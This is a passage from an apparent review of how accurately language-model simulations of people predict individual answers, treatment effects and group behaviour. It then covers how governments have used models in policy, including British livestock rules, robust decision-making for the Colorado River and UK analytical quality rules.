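Researchers use these simulations to predict how a particular person will answer, how much a treatment such as a leaflet will change the average answer, and what a whole group will do once its members react to one another. A simulation that does one of these tasks well may do another badly. Suppose 60 people out of 100 support a carbon tax, and a leaflet persuades five more. A simulation that reproduces everyone's original answer, with or without the leaflet, will be right about 95 of the 100 people afterwards, but it will predict that the leaflet has no effect.

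The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example in 1978 to show how far a group's behaviour can differ from that of its average member. In a crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, another will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins sets off the next, and everybody riots. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only one person riots. A simulation that is slightly wrong about one member of the crowd, but almost exactly right about the average, could therefore be completely wrong about how many people riot.

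### Predicting one person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough of the favourable tests, reported in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes for decades, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated the measures two weeks later so the researchers could see how consistently each person responded.

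The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats its best-known result, which is that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own. The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. They removed the questions they were predicting from the profiles and got these results:

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers correct |
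|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| A small language model trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

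Scoring simulations relative to people's own consistency makes them sound more accurate than they are. The interview simulations now reach 87% on that scale (69.4/79.5), but giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75%. Demographic facts hardly improve on that baseline. Interviews and surveys together close two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency, which is a substantial gain. The decision trees did equally well, but they had to be trained on other people's answers to the same question. The prompted model needs no such answers, so a government could use it on a question that nobody has asked before.

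The model was much less accurate at predicting people's choices in money games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 when it was given both interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by an average of 0.21. The two-hour interviews helped the model predict what people would say about politics and religion, but not what they would do with money, which matters for many policies.

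### The "funhouse mirrors" study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more discouraging result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They used GPT-4.1 to build each twin from one American's answers to about 500 questions, then compared the twins with their human counterparts on 164 outcomes in 19 studies. Many of the studies were new, so their results could not have been in the model's training text. The study covered 1,784 people and appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*. Gupta (2026) was very probably reporting on the same study in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, published in *Science News* in September.

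Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the human's, as a share of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.75, compared with 0.63 for random answers and 0.82 for people repeating earlier tasks. Twins built from 14 demographic facts did almost as well. The full profiles were more useful for ranking people, but the correlation between twins and humans was only about 0.2. Conventional machine learning would need answers to the new question from about 180 people to do as well.

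The twins also estimated averages poorly. For a typical outcome, their average was 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, a squared error of about 0.12σ², where σ is the standard deviation. The average of *n* people chosen at random has an expected squared error of σ²/*n*, which equals 0.12σ² when *n* is about eight. A ministry could therefore estimate the average about as accurately by polling eight random citizens as by consulting the whole panel of twins. Adding more twins would not help, because they all share the language model's bias.

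The researchers identified five distortions:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252).
- Stereotyping: the twins were closer still to versions built from demographic facts alone (0.132).
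- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance.
- Ideological bias: the twins gave more trusting answers about other people and were more accepting of technology, including hiring by algorithm.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins showed near-perfect knowledge on factual questions and escaped some common errors of judgement.

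Newer models have not clearly solved these problems. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. But in the rerun by Park and colleagues, Opus 5.5 overcame the first two distortions when it had both interviews and surveys. Its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and matched those of a simulation without a profile 64% of the time. In the money games, it was still as hyper-rational as it had been with demographic facts alone. The two studies differ in more than the model, since the General Social Survey is famous and most of Peng's questions were not. Peng's data are public, so running Opus 5.5 on the same 19 studies could show how much the model matters.

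Governments usually want to know how people would answer if circumstances changed, which is harder to predict than their current opinions. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about subjects such as universal health care, public surveillance and denser housing. The best model inferred people's current views correctly 78% of the time. For new situations, the best result was 69%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 86% for the people themselves when they answered again two weeks later. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether someone would change their mind only 49% of the time, though it got the direction of a change right 89% of the time. Longer interviews did not reliably improve the predictions.

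The kind of profile matters as well as its length. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used three small models to predict how real users would reply to a post or news article. The models did better with examples of a user's past replies than with a written biography. Training them on other users' replies improved the results in English, but in Luxembourgish it made the predicted replies look more authentic while moving their meaning further from what people wrote.

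### Too little variety

Simulated people tend to be too alike, even when their average is right. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found less of it among simulated people than in human populations. The Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) found that simulated respondents made some opinions look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. Both errors could come from applying the average-person assumption to each group, treating all its members as typical.

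This matters most when a policy depends on unusual people. Suppose the amounts households would pay for a service follow a bell curve with a mean of £100 and a standard deviation of £50. At a price of £200, about 23 households in 1,000 would buy it. In the rerun by Park and colleagues, the demographic simulations' answers had a standard deviation 70% as large as people's. With that narrower spread, the forecast would be 2 buyers in 1,000. Interviews and surveys raised the 70% to 87%, which would give about 11 buyers.

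"Decision models", which return a probability for each option on a fixed list, may simulate people better than language models do. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten of them with eight language models, using a survey of household spending, several economic games and a field experiment on the labour market. The best decision models reproduced the variation in people's responses more closely in all three, and were about ten times as fast as the fastest language model. They were worse at identifying the most common choice in the games.

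More detailed profiles can also bias the results. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, reports a "blue-shift", in which more detailed descriptions of simulated people led to more progressive results. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in simulations based on people's own interviews and survey answers. The bias may depend on who writes the description, though the two groups also used different models and tasks.

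### Predicting the effect of a treatment

The best-known evidence on treatment effects comes from Luke Hewitt and three colleagues, who in 2024 collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. They gave GPT-4 the text that participants in each group had read, along with varied demographic profiles, and compared the average simulated answers between groups. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) adds that GPT-4 was in many cases more reliable than human experts. *Nature* published Hewitt's study in 2026, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026).

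This is strong evidence that language models can tell which treatments in survey experiments have large effects and which have small ones. But the correlation would be the same if every prediction were five times too large, and the predictions were generally too large. They were also much less accurate for a set of very large studies that each compared many treatments for the same problem. Those studies are closer to what a health department has to do, which is choose between similar treatments.

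In the five experiments run by Park and colleagues, Opus 5.5 overestimated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 when given demographic profiles. With interviews and surveys, the median factor was 4.9. The simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, though five experiments are too few to establish much. In one experiment, the treatment had no detectable effect on people, but the demographic simulations showed a clear positive effect and the survey-based ones showed a clear negative effect.

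Errors of this size matter because most real policies have small effects. Suppose a reminder raises vaccination by one percentage point but would need to raise it by three to justify its cost. A simulation that inflates effects fivefold would predict a rise of five points, making the reminder appear worth funding. The same simulation could still be useful for narrowing fifty draft letters to five before a real trial.

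*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested predictions of behaviour rather than survey answers. Its system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy, but was much less accurate on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics publications, so some of the results may have been in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues found signs of this problem in their digital twins. People tend to keep a preselected option, and the twins showed this effect strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same effect.

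*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* argues that researchers cannot infer from a model's realistic answers that its predicted effects are accurate. The carbon tax example shows why this is right. Testing a predicted effect requires comparing it with a real experiment, preferably one whose results came out after the model's training ended.

### Predicting what a group will do

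In the simulated town of Smallville, the number of residents who knew about a Valentine's Day party rose from one to 13 in two days. The share of the 300 possible pairs of residents who knew each other rose from 16.7% to 74%. Human judges rated how believable the residents were, but Smallville has no real counterpart against which to check how fast news and friendships spread.

Such checks are still uncommon. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulations that use language models. In 22 of them, the main form of validation was a judgement that the results were believable, and 15 of these used no other form. Sometimes another language model made the judgement.

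Some tests look at group behaviour. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (2024), whose lead author works for the company Artificial Societies, studied 33,299 chatbots on a simulated social network. The chatbots formed communities around a shared language and, among those that mostly used English, around similar posts. People form groups in the same way, but this resemblance does not show that the chatbots would respond to a new policy as people would.

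The results of a group simulation can also depend on details that should not matter. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of simulated players choose in each of ten rounds whether to cooperate. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 5. The researchers told every player to be strategic and maximise its points, but wrote this instruction sometimes as a paragraph and sometimes as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower when the instruction was a list.

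The largest gap between formats was about as big with Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 point with DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who used only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format hardly mattered. Changing how the program presented the history of the game made little difference. A newer model does not guarantee a more stable simulation, so researchers have to check each model and each design choice.

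Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 social media users with fixed views on AI regulation. When like-minded users were slightly more connected from the start, the share of interaction between people with the same view was 54% instead of 46%, which changed the conversation from mostly mixed to mostly divided. The researchers do not consider this a fault, since real networks differ too, but it means that a modeller who invents the network largely determines the result. They advise that a claim about policy needs wider checks than a claim that something might happen. Passing those checks would still not show that a simulation is accurate, because it could produce the same wrong result in every format.

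Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that many of these simulations consist mainly of agents exchanging messages and leave out most of what governs behaviour, such as prices, laws, enforcement and what a platform shows people. If a tax authority doubles the chance of an audit, for example, the modeller of a simulation made only of conversations can do little except add a sentence about it to the prompt, and the result then depends on how the language model responds to that sentence. Li and Tao want modellers to specify the environment explicitly, including what each agent can see and when it acts. Modellers would again have the difficulty of finding evidence for every rule, but it would at least be clear which rules they had assumed.

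### Dutch tenants and energy renovation

Xia, Horian and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents*, applied the method to a policy problem. Insulating a rented home can lower the heating bill, but tenants may fear higher rent, weeks of disruption or having to move out. The researchers had survey answers from 1,068 tenants in the Netherlands and assigned each tenant one of seven "barrier" personas, such as Financially Alarmed, and one of five "benefit" personas, such as Personal Comfort Seekers. They described both personas in the prompt and told the model to think briefly about burdens, uncertainty and gains. They then had it answer a survey question, such as how much the tenant cared about a warmer home, on a scale from 1 to 5.

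The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already several years old, and two small models that anyone can download. They also trained the small models on 4,600 of the survey answers and tested them on the rest. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the share of tenants who gave each answer.

| Method | Exact answers | Within one point | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo without personas | 24.8% | 67.8% | 1.48 |
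| GPT-3.5-turbo with personas and reasoning | 30.9% | 73.8% | 1.03 |
| Ministral 8B, trained on example answers | 37.0% | 76.1% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with rewards for close answers | 36.4% | 78.4% | 0.87 |
| Answering 3 every time | 36.0% | 73.3% | 0.91 |

Personas clearly helped GPT-3.5-turbo, but answering 3 every time would still have produced more exact matches and a lower average error. The trained models did only slightly better than that baseline, and even this gain may be overstated. The paper describes assigning personas based partly on each tenant's "observed survey pattern". If that pattern includes answers about renovation, the prompt already contained part of what the model had to predict.

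The models made their largest errors on the tenants with the strongest views. Among the barrier personas, the average error across all the models was 1.20 points for the Financially Alarmed and 1.18 for the Confident Acceptors, compared with 0.71 for The Uncertain. A landlord planning a renovation most needs to know how many tenants are firmly for or against it.

The researchers checked the simulation only against survey answers. They did not compare two policies, and they had no record of whether tenants later agreed to a renovation. The study therefore tests predictions of individual opinions and gives no evidence about the effect of a subsidy or a rent guarantee. A better test is available, because Dutch landlords generally need 70% of the tenants to agree before renovating a block of ten or more homes. The team could predict the share who will agree in each of fifty blocks, publish the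 predictions before the tenants decide, and compare them with a baseline such as the average share in earlier projects. A current language model might well do better than GPT-3.5-turbo, and this test would show whether it improves enough to help a landlord.

### Commercial use

Companies already sell simulated people. Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, which has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues. A competitor, Aaru, sells forecasts from simulated populations. Researchers have also built larger simulations for policy questions, and *Conditional Endorsement* mentions one that modelled a universal basic income with more than 10,000 agents. Using more agents does not remove the bias they all share.

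The public evidence from business is mixed. *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a comparison of simulated and real customers in four product studies. On average, the simulated customers were willing to pay 86% more than real ones for a chocolate product, but only 3% more for a glass bottle. Even for the bottle, the distribution of amounts differed enough between the two groups to change the modelled results of setting a price.

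*A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with about 330,000 customers. Customers responded more often to two kinds of financial offer when the bank used digital twins to help personalise its messages. The trial compared these messages with the bank's usual ones, so personalisation of any kind might have had the same effect. To find out what the twins contributed, the bank could have had its own staff personalise the messages for a third group of customers.

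## How governments use models

A government that consults a model before choosing a policy can rarely find out what it would have chosen without it. Researchers therefore mostly study how models affect decisions by interviewing officials, surveying agencies, reviewing joint projects and writing up their own. This evidence can show whether officials adopted a result, what confused them and what they argued about, but not whether the model led to a better decision. Modellers also wrote most of these studies, and they have little reason to publish accounts of projects that officials ignored.

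The sociologist Carol Weiss pointed out in 1979 that officials use research to solve problems, to justify decisions they have already made, and to put off awkward ones. A modeller who reports that a government "used" a simulation, or that it "informed" a policy, could be describing any of these.

### Modellers' reports on their own work

Gilbert and colleagues describe seven models from their own experience. One of these researchers works for Risk Solutions, the consultancy that led the work on three of the seven, including the clearest success, a model called Silent Spread. After the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001, British farmers who brought in an animal could not move any livestock off the farm for the next 20 days. The agriculture department commissioned a study of this standstill in September 2002 and needed the answer by early 2003, before the spring sales. It did not routinely record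 animal movements at the time, so the consultants kept the model deliberately simple and built it with help from officials, vets and the industry. In the model, the size of an outbreak depended much more on how soon somebody detected the disease than on the length of the standstill. The government cut the standstill to six days in return for commitments from the industry.

Gilbert and colleagues call the model critical to that decision. They think helping to build the model led people to accept the result, even though many had distrusted modelling since the 2001 cull.

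Another of the models represented businesses that take water from English rivers under a licensing system from the 1960s, which the government wanted to reform. It revealed unwelcome side effects of the proposed rules, and officials improved the design. The team also had to spend much of its time calculating costs and benefits for an official form. Gilbert and colleagues considered those figures less valuable than what everyone learned by stating each rule precisely enough to program it.

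The modelling teams conclude that the understanding gained from building a model often matters more than the numbers it produces. This is plausible, because writing a rule as code exposes gaps that can go unnoticed in a policy paper. But it is also a convenient conclusion for anyone whose numbers are doubtful. It would be more convincing if the teams had recorded what officials expected before the modelling began and which of those expectations changed.

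The other cases are more mixed. Ethiopian officials liked using a model of soil conservation to structure their discussions, but said that they had no freedom to innovate and that people below them needed the model more. A model of public health messages during flu epidemics had no data linking the messages to what people did.

The European Commission paid for a simulation of research funding while it was designing Horizon 2020, a programme worth about €77 billion. Its officials met the modellers only at the beginning, middle and end of the project, and some of them changed jobs. By the end, the officials understood the model poorly. Gilbert and colleagues report that the simulation still informed the programme's design, although they say that modelling without close and repeated contact with its users is nearly always of little or no value.

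Modellers reportedly meet several obstacles in government. Ministers need answers faster than most teams can build a model, and departments often lack the skills or the flexible contracts to buy one. When a decision is risky, officials tend to rely on familiar kinds of evidence, and the policy a model supports may be politically impossible. Few models are maintained after their first use. By 2018 only one of the seven models was still maintained, a detailed simulation of foot-and-mouth that officials had used in the 2007 outbreak.

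### How models can mislead officials

In *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019) warn that models can mislead policymakers. They start with the Newfoundland cod fishery, where officials trusted a model's estimates over the warnings of inshore fishers. Once a department has a model, they argue, it gives less weight to evidence that does not fit into the model. A forecast can also give officials a false sense of security, so they do not plan for the worst case. And a model can make a dispute about values, such as whether jobs matter more than fish, look like a technical question.

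They also warn that once officials accept a model, it tends to spread to new uses without anyone retesting it. They say it may be better not to use a model if nobody knows whether it applies to the new case. Gilbert and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that failing to model a complex and risky policy would be unethical. The better advice depends on what officials would rely on instead of a model. In Newfoundland, officials had the fishers' reports, which were right, while in the dispute over the standstill they had two entrenched camps and very little data.

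Edmonds and ní Aodha would still use agent-based models to look for ways a policy could go wrong. In one example, they let a simulated ecosystem of plants and fish evolve, then ran it forward from the same saved state 20 times at each of several levels of fishing. Taking 50 fish per time step gave the highest average catch, but at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run. An official who chose the level with the highest average catch would therefore risk destroying the fishery.

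The artificial ecosystem may not resemble any real one, so the figure of 30 can't be used to set actual quotas. It would not be a safe limit even in the model, since 20 runs would show no extinctions about a third of the time if the risk were 5% (0.95²⁰ is 0.36). The exercise is useful as a warning that an average can hide a risk of extinction.

### Working with policymakers

A review of published projects gives a broader picture than either set of authors can from their own experience. For *Making Sense of Collaborative Challenges in Agent-based Modelling for Policy-Making*, Belfrage, Lorig and Davidsson searched for papers on agent-based models that researchers had built with policymakers, and found 18 that reported difficulties in working together. They sorted 46 difficulties into five groups: the scope of the project, politics, management, understanding the model and believing it. The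 review cannot show how common such difficulties are, because it left out papers that reported none. It is also not fully independent of Gilbert and colleagues' account, because eight of the 46 difficulties come only from the Horizon 2020 project.

Officials often wanted things the modellers did not think they could provide. Several asked for predictions from models meant to test assumptions, and the Commission's staff wanted the team to present its findings as "recommendations".

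People who help build a model do not always accept its results. In a groundwater project in Chicago, participants turned against the simulation when it showed that their favoured policies would miss the targets in their own plan. In another water project, the participants had jointly checked the model, but two of them avoided its implications for future growth by arguing that the same measures would have worked if adopted decades earlier.

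Belfrage and colleagues recommend involving policymakers early, agreeing on a plan, explaining the model's limits and working quickly. They also want modellers to let policymakers shape the design and to minimise their own influence on it. This approach respects the authority of elected governments, but a minister who chooses the assumptions, the scenarios and the measure of success can largely determine the result, so someone outside the project needs to check those choices.

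### Choosing a policy without a forecast

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a four-step method for officials who have to make decisions without a reliable forecast. It is now known as decision-making under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is "deep" when experts cannot agree on how likely the possible futures are.

1. List the policies, and state what would count as acceptable performance.
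2. Run each policy through a model under hundreds or thousands of plausible futures, without saying how likely each one is.
3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. Choose a policy that does tolerably well across most of the futures, or redesign one to remove its weakness and test it again.

There are several ways to define "tolerably well", and one of them uses regret. The regret of policy *p* in future *f* is the gap between its result and the best result that any available policy *q* would have given in that future:

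$$R(p,f) = \max_{q} V(q,f) - V(p,f)$$

Suppose a city can either keep relying on its river or build a desalination plant. The table shows the net benefit of each option in millions of pounds.

| | Wet future | Middling future | Dry future | Average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the river | 100 | 80 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Build the plant | 60 | 55 | 50 | 55 | 40 |

Relying on the river is better on average. Its worst regret comes in the dry future, when the city would have been 50 better off with the plant. The plant's worst regret is 40, in the wet future, so a city that wants to limit its worst regret builds the plant.

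The average treats the three futures as equally likely, which nobody knows to be true. But the city can work out how much this assumption matters. If the wet and middling futures are equally likely, the river has the higher average as long as the chance of the dry future is below about 39%. So experts who can't agree on whether that chance is 10% or 30% don't need to settle the matter.

Minimising the worst regret also has a weakness, because the answer depends on which futures the analyst includes. If the analyst adds a very wet future in which the river yields 120 and the plant 60, the plant's worst regret rises to 60. The city would then rely on the river, although the risk of drought has not changed. Leaving a future out amounts to giving it a probability of zero, so the method reduces the need to judge probabilities but does not remove it.

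### The Colorado River

The American government recently used this method to plan how it will run Lake Powell and Lake Mead, two reservoirs on the Colorado River, after the current rules expire at the end of 2026. Past planning there shows the danger of relying on one estimate. According to the Department of the Interior's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), the agreement that divides the water assumed a flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year (an acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot), based on flows from 1906 to 1921. From 2000 to 2024, the flow averaged 12.9 million acre-feet a year.

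The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, describes the analysis in *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026). It combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting levels for the reservoirs, and simulated every policy in all 1,200 resulting futures, up to 2060. One measure of a policy was the share of futures in which Lake Powell never fell below 3,500 feet above sea level, ten feet above the lowest level at which the dam can generate electricity. A computer then searched for the flow conditions that best separated the futures in which a policy met its goal from those in which it didn't.

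One policy, called Supply Driven, would probably let the lake fall below 3,500 feet if the river averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over its driest decade. The river averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021, so officials could see that the policy would probably fail if that drought returned, without having to agree on how likely that was. This result is more dependable than the policies' overall scores, which are shares of the 1,200 futures and would be different if the bureau had included more dry ones.

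The analysis influenced the options the bureau considered. The bureau put a version of the model online in November 2023, and within two years 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies. The bureau says the tool played a major part in shaping one of the policies it formally considered and helped three federal agencies agree on the goals behind another.

It is much less clear that this improved the decision. The final plan, published in July 2026, sets wide limits for ten years and leaves the details to guidelines that the government will reissue about every two years. For example, releases from Lake Powell may range from 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year. This flexibility makes sense when nobody can forecast the flow, but the government also wanted to leave room for a deal among the seven states that share the river, and might have chosen a flexible plan for that reason alone.

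The states had still not agreed when the government finalised the plan in August (Winslow 2026, *Feds finalize plan for managing the Colorado River with no state deal*). *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona* (Snider 2026) said the plan might lead to a wave of lawsuits. According to Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough*, some experts had already complained that the January draft did not cut water use enough in some scenarios and did not allow for the scarcity that climate change will bring.

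The 1,200 futures varied the river's flow and the reservoirs' starting levels, but not how the states or their farmers would respond to cuts. The bureau therefore covered uncertainty about the water thoroughly but largely assumed that behaviour would stay fixed. Researchers could test whether the method improves decisions by giving the same planning problem to two groups of water managers, only one of which has the tool, and scoring their plans on futures that neither group has seen.

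### Quality rules in Britain

Some failures happen simply because somebody made a mistake in the arithmetic. In 2012 the British government cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding errors in its modelling. It then reviewed its models and produced a rulebook, *The AQuA Book* (short for Analytical Quality Assurance), which is now in its second edition (Government Analysis Function, 2025).

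Under these rules, a commissioner asks for each piece of government analysis, an analyst does it, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person may fill several of these roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must always be different people. The amount of checking should match the risk, so a quick estimate for a minor decision may need only a colleague's review, while a complex model behind a large budget may need outside experts. Analysts should also keep a log of every assumption, with its likely effect, how reliable it is and who approved it.

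Under the rules, verification means checking that the model matches its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its users' purpose. This kind of validation is a looser test than the usual one, because a model could pass without anyone having compared its past forecasts with what happened.

The 2025 edition adds guidance on models that several departments share, and on "black box" models, including most AI, whose workings are hard to inspect. Departments must assess the risks of these as they would for any other model. According to the guidance, this will be hard because an assurer can't read through a neural network the way they can a spreadsheet.

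Serious errors have still occurred under the rules. In 2023, eight years after the rulebook's first edition, the Department for Education found that it had undercounted pupils and promised English schools about £370 million more than its budget allowed. The rulebook presents the case as an example of openness because the department commissioned an outside review and published it. Nobody has measured how many errors the rules have prevented. They are better suited to catching a wrong pupil count than a wrong assumption about how people will react to a policy, because the assurer may well share the analyst's assumption.

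### Proposals for simulated people

Governments have few rules specifically for simulations built on language models, and few officials have used one. Li, Das and Shirado (2025) give the most detailed account of such use in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*. They studied their own system, working for 16 months with five members of a university's emergency team.

The team distrusted the first version, in which 100 simulated students spread rumours online, because they had no way to check it against real conversations. They became more interested when the researchers simulated the annual graduation ceremony. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the researchers saw that over half the crowd were family and friends, whom the simulation had left out, and that the worst crowding was near the families' seats, where students went to find their relatives. The final version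 had about 13,000 simulated people. GPT-4.1 generated their destinations and conversations, and ordinary rules controlled their movement.

In a simulated storm, opening an unused exit let 80% of the crowd leave in 23% less time, while moving the stewards made little difference. The team adopted two of the researchers' three proposals, on training stewards and on using different procedures for different emergencies. The third, to open the exit, went to a feasibility review.

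The team used its simulation, as few such projects do, but the simulation's accuracy in an emergency is unknown. The team judged that the simulated crowd left an ordinary ceremony much as the real one had, and then trusted the simulation for storms and bomb threats, when people may behave quite differently. The researchers also did not compare it with a conventional crowd model, which might have identified the same exit at far less cost. An evacuation drill would test both models.

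Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that someone planning an attack could use the same kind of simulation to find where a crowd is most vulnerable. Similarly, a government could use a simulation of immigrants to improve their access to health care or to make deportations more effective. Greater accuracy would make the harmful uses more effective too. They propose three preconditions:

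- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. The historical data behind them partly reflect past discrimination, so a simulation can present its effects as facts about the group.
- Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The people concerned should help to choose the scenarios and outcomes, and should be able to contest the results.
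- Nobody should simulate without accountability. The public record should show who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

They also want developers to publish a report on how they built and tested each simulation, and to update it with the simulation's successes and failures in use.

The third precondition is the strongest, and it supplies the outside check that Belfrage and colleagues' advice lacks. The second would be better if it treated any divergence between a simulation and a community's own reports as a reason to investigate, rather than as a failure of the simulation, as Luo and colleagues propose. People can describe their past far better than a model can, but they are not always good at predicting what they will do. Stockholm's residents, for example, underestimated how much the congestion charge would cut their driving.

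In *Human-Simulation Interaction*, Chen (2026) proposes instead that people stop treating these simulations as forecasts. Chen draws on Bankes's 1993 distinction between consolidative modelling, which gathers what is known into one model that stands in for the real system, and exploratory modelling, which runs many plausible models to see how the conclusions change. Users of older agent-based models could move a slider and watch the pattern shift, but language models answer in fluent prose, which encourages officials to judge each answer separately instead of comparing many runs. The tool *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) takes the exploratory approach by letting policymakers intervene in a running simulation and compare the branches that follow.

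Chen acknowledges that exploration can also produce false confidence. An official who can branch a simulation can keep running branches until one supports the policy the minister already wants. The Colorado planners had some protection against this because they defined acceptable performance and tested every policy against the same 1,200 futures. Modellers who simulate people could do the same, though their futures would also have to cover different language models and prompts.

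Officials who use models to explore possible futures still need numbers. *Negotiating a Future that is not like the Past* (Elsenbroich and Badham, 2022) describes agent-based models as a source of "justified stories", or plausible futures that nobody necessarily expects. Its example is a model for health planners in North East England during the pandemic. Users adjusted the model's settings until it reproduced past hospital admissions, then ran it forward under different restrictions to estimate how many beds they would need. A planner who opens a ward because of that estimate is relying on a conditional prediction, even if the modellers call it a story, and should compare it with the admissions that follow.
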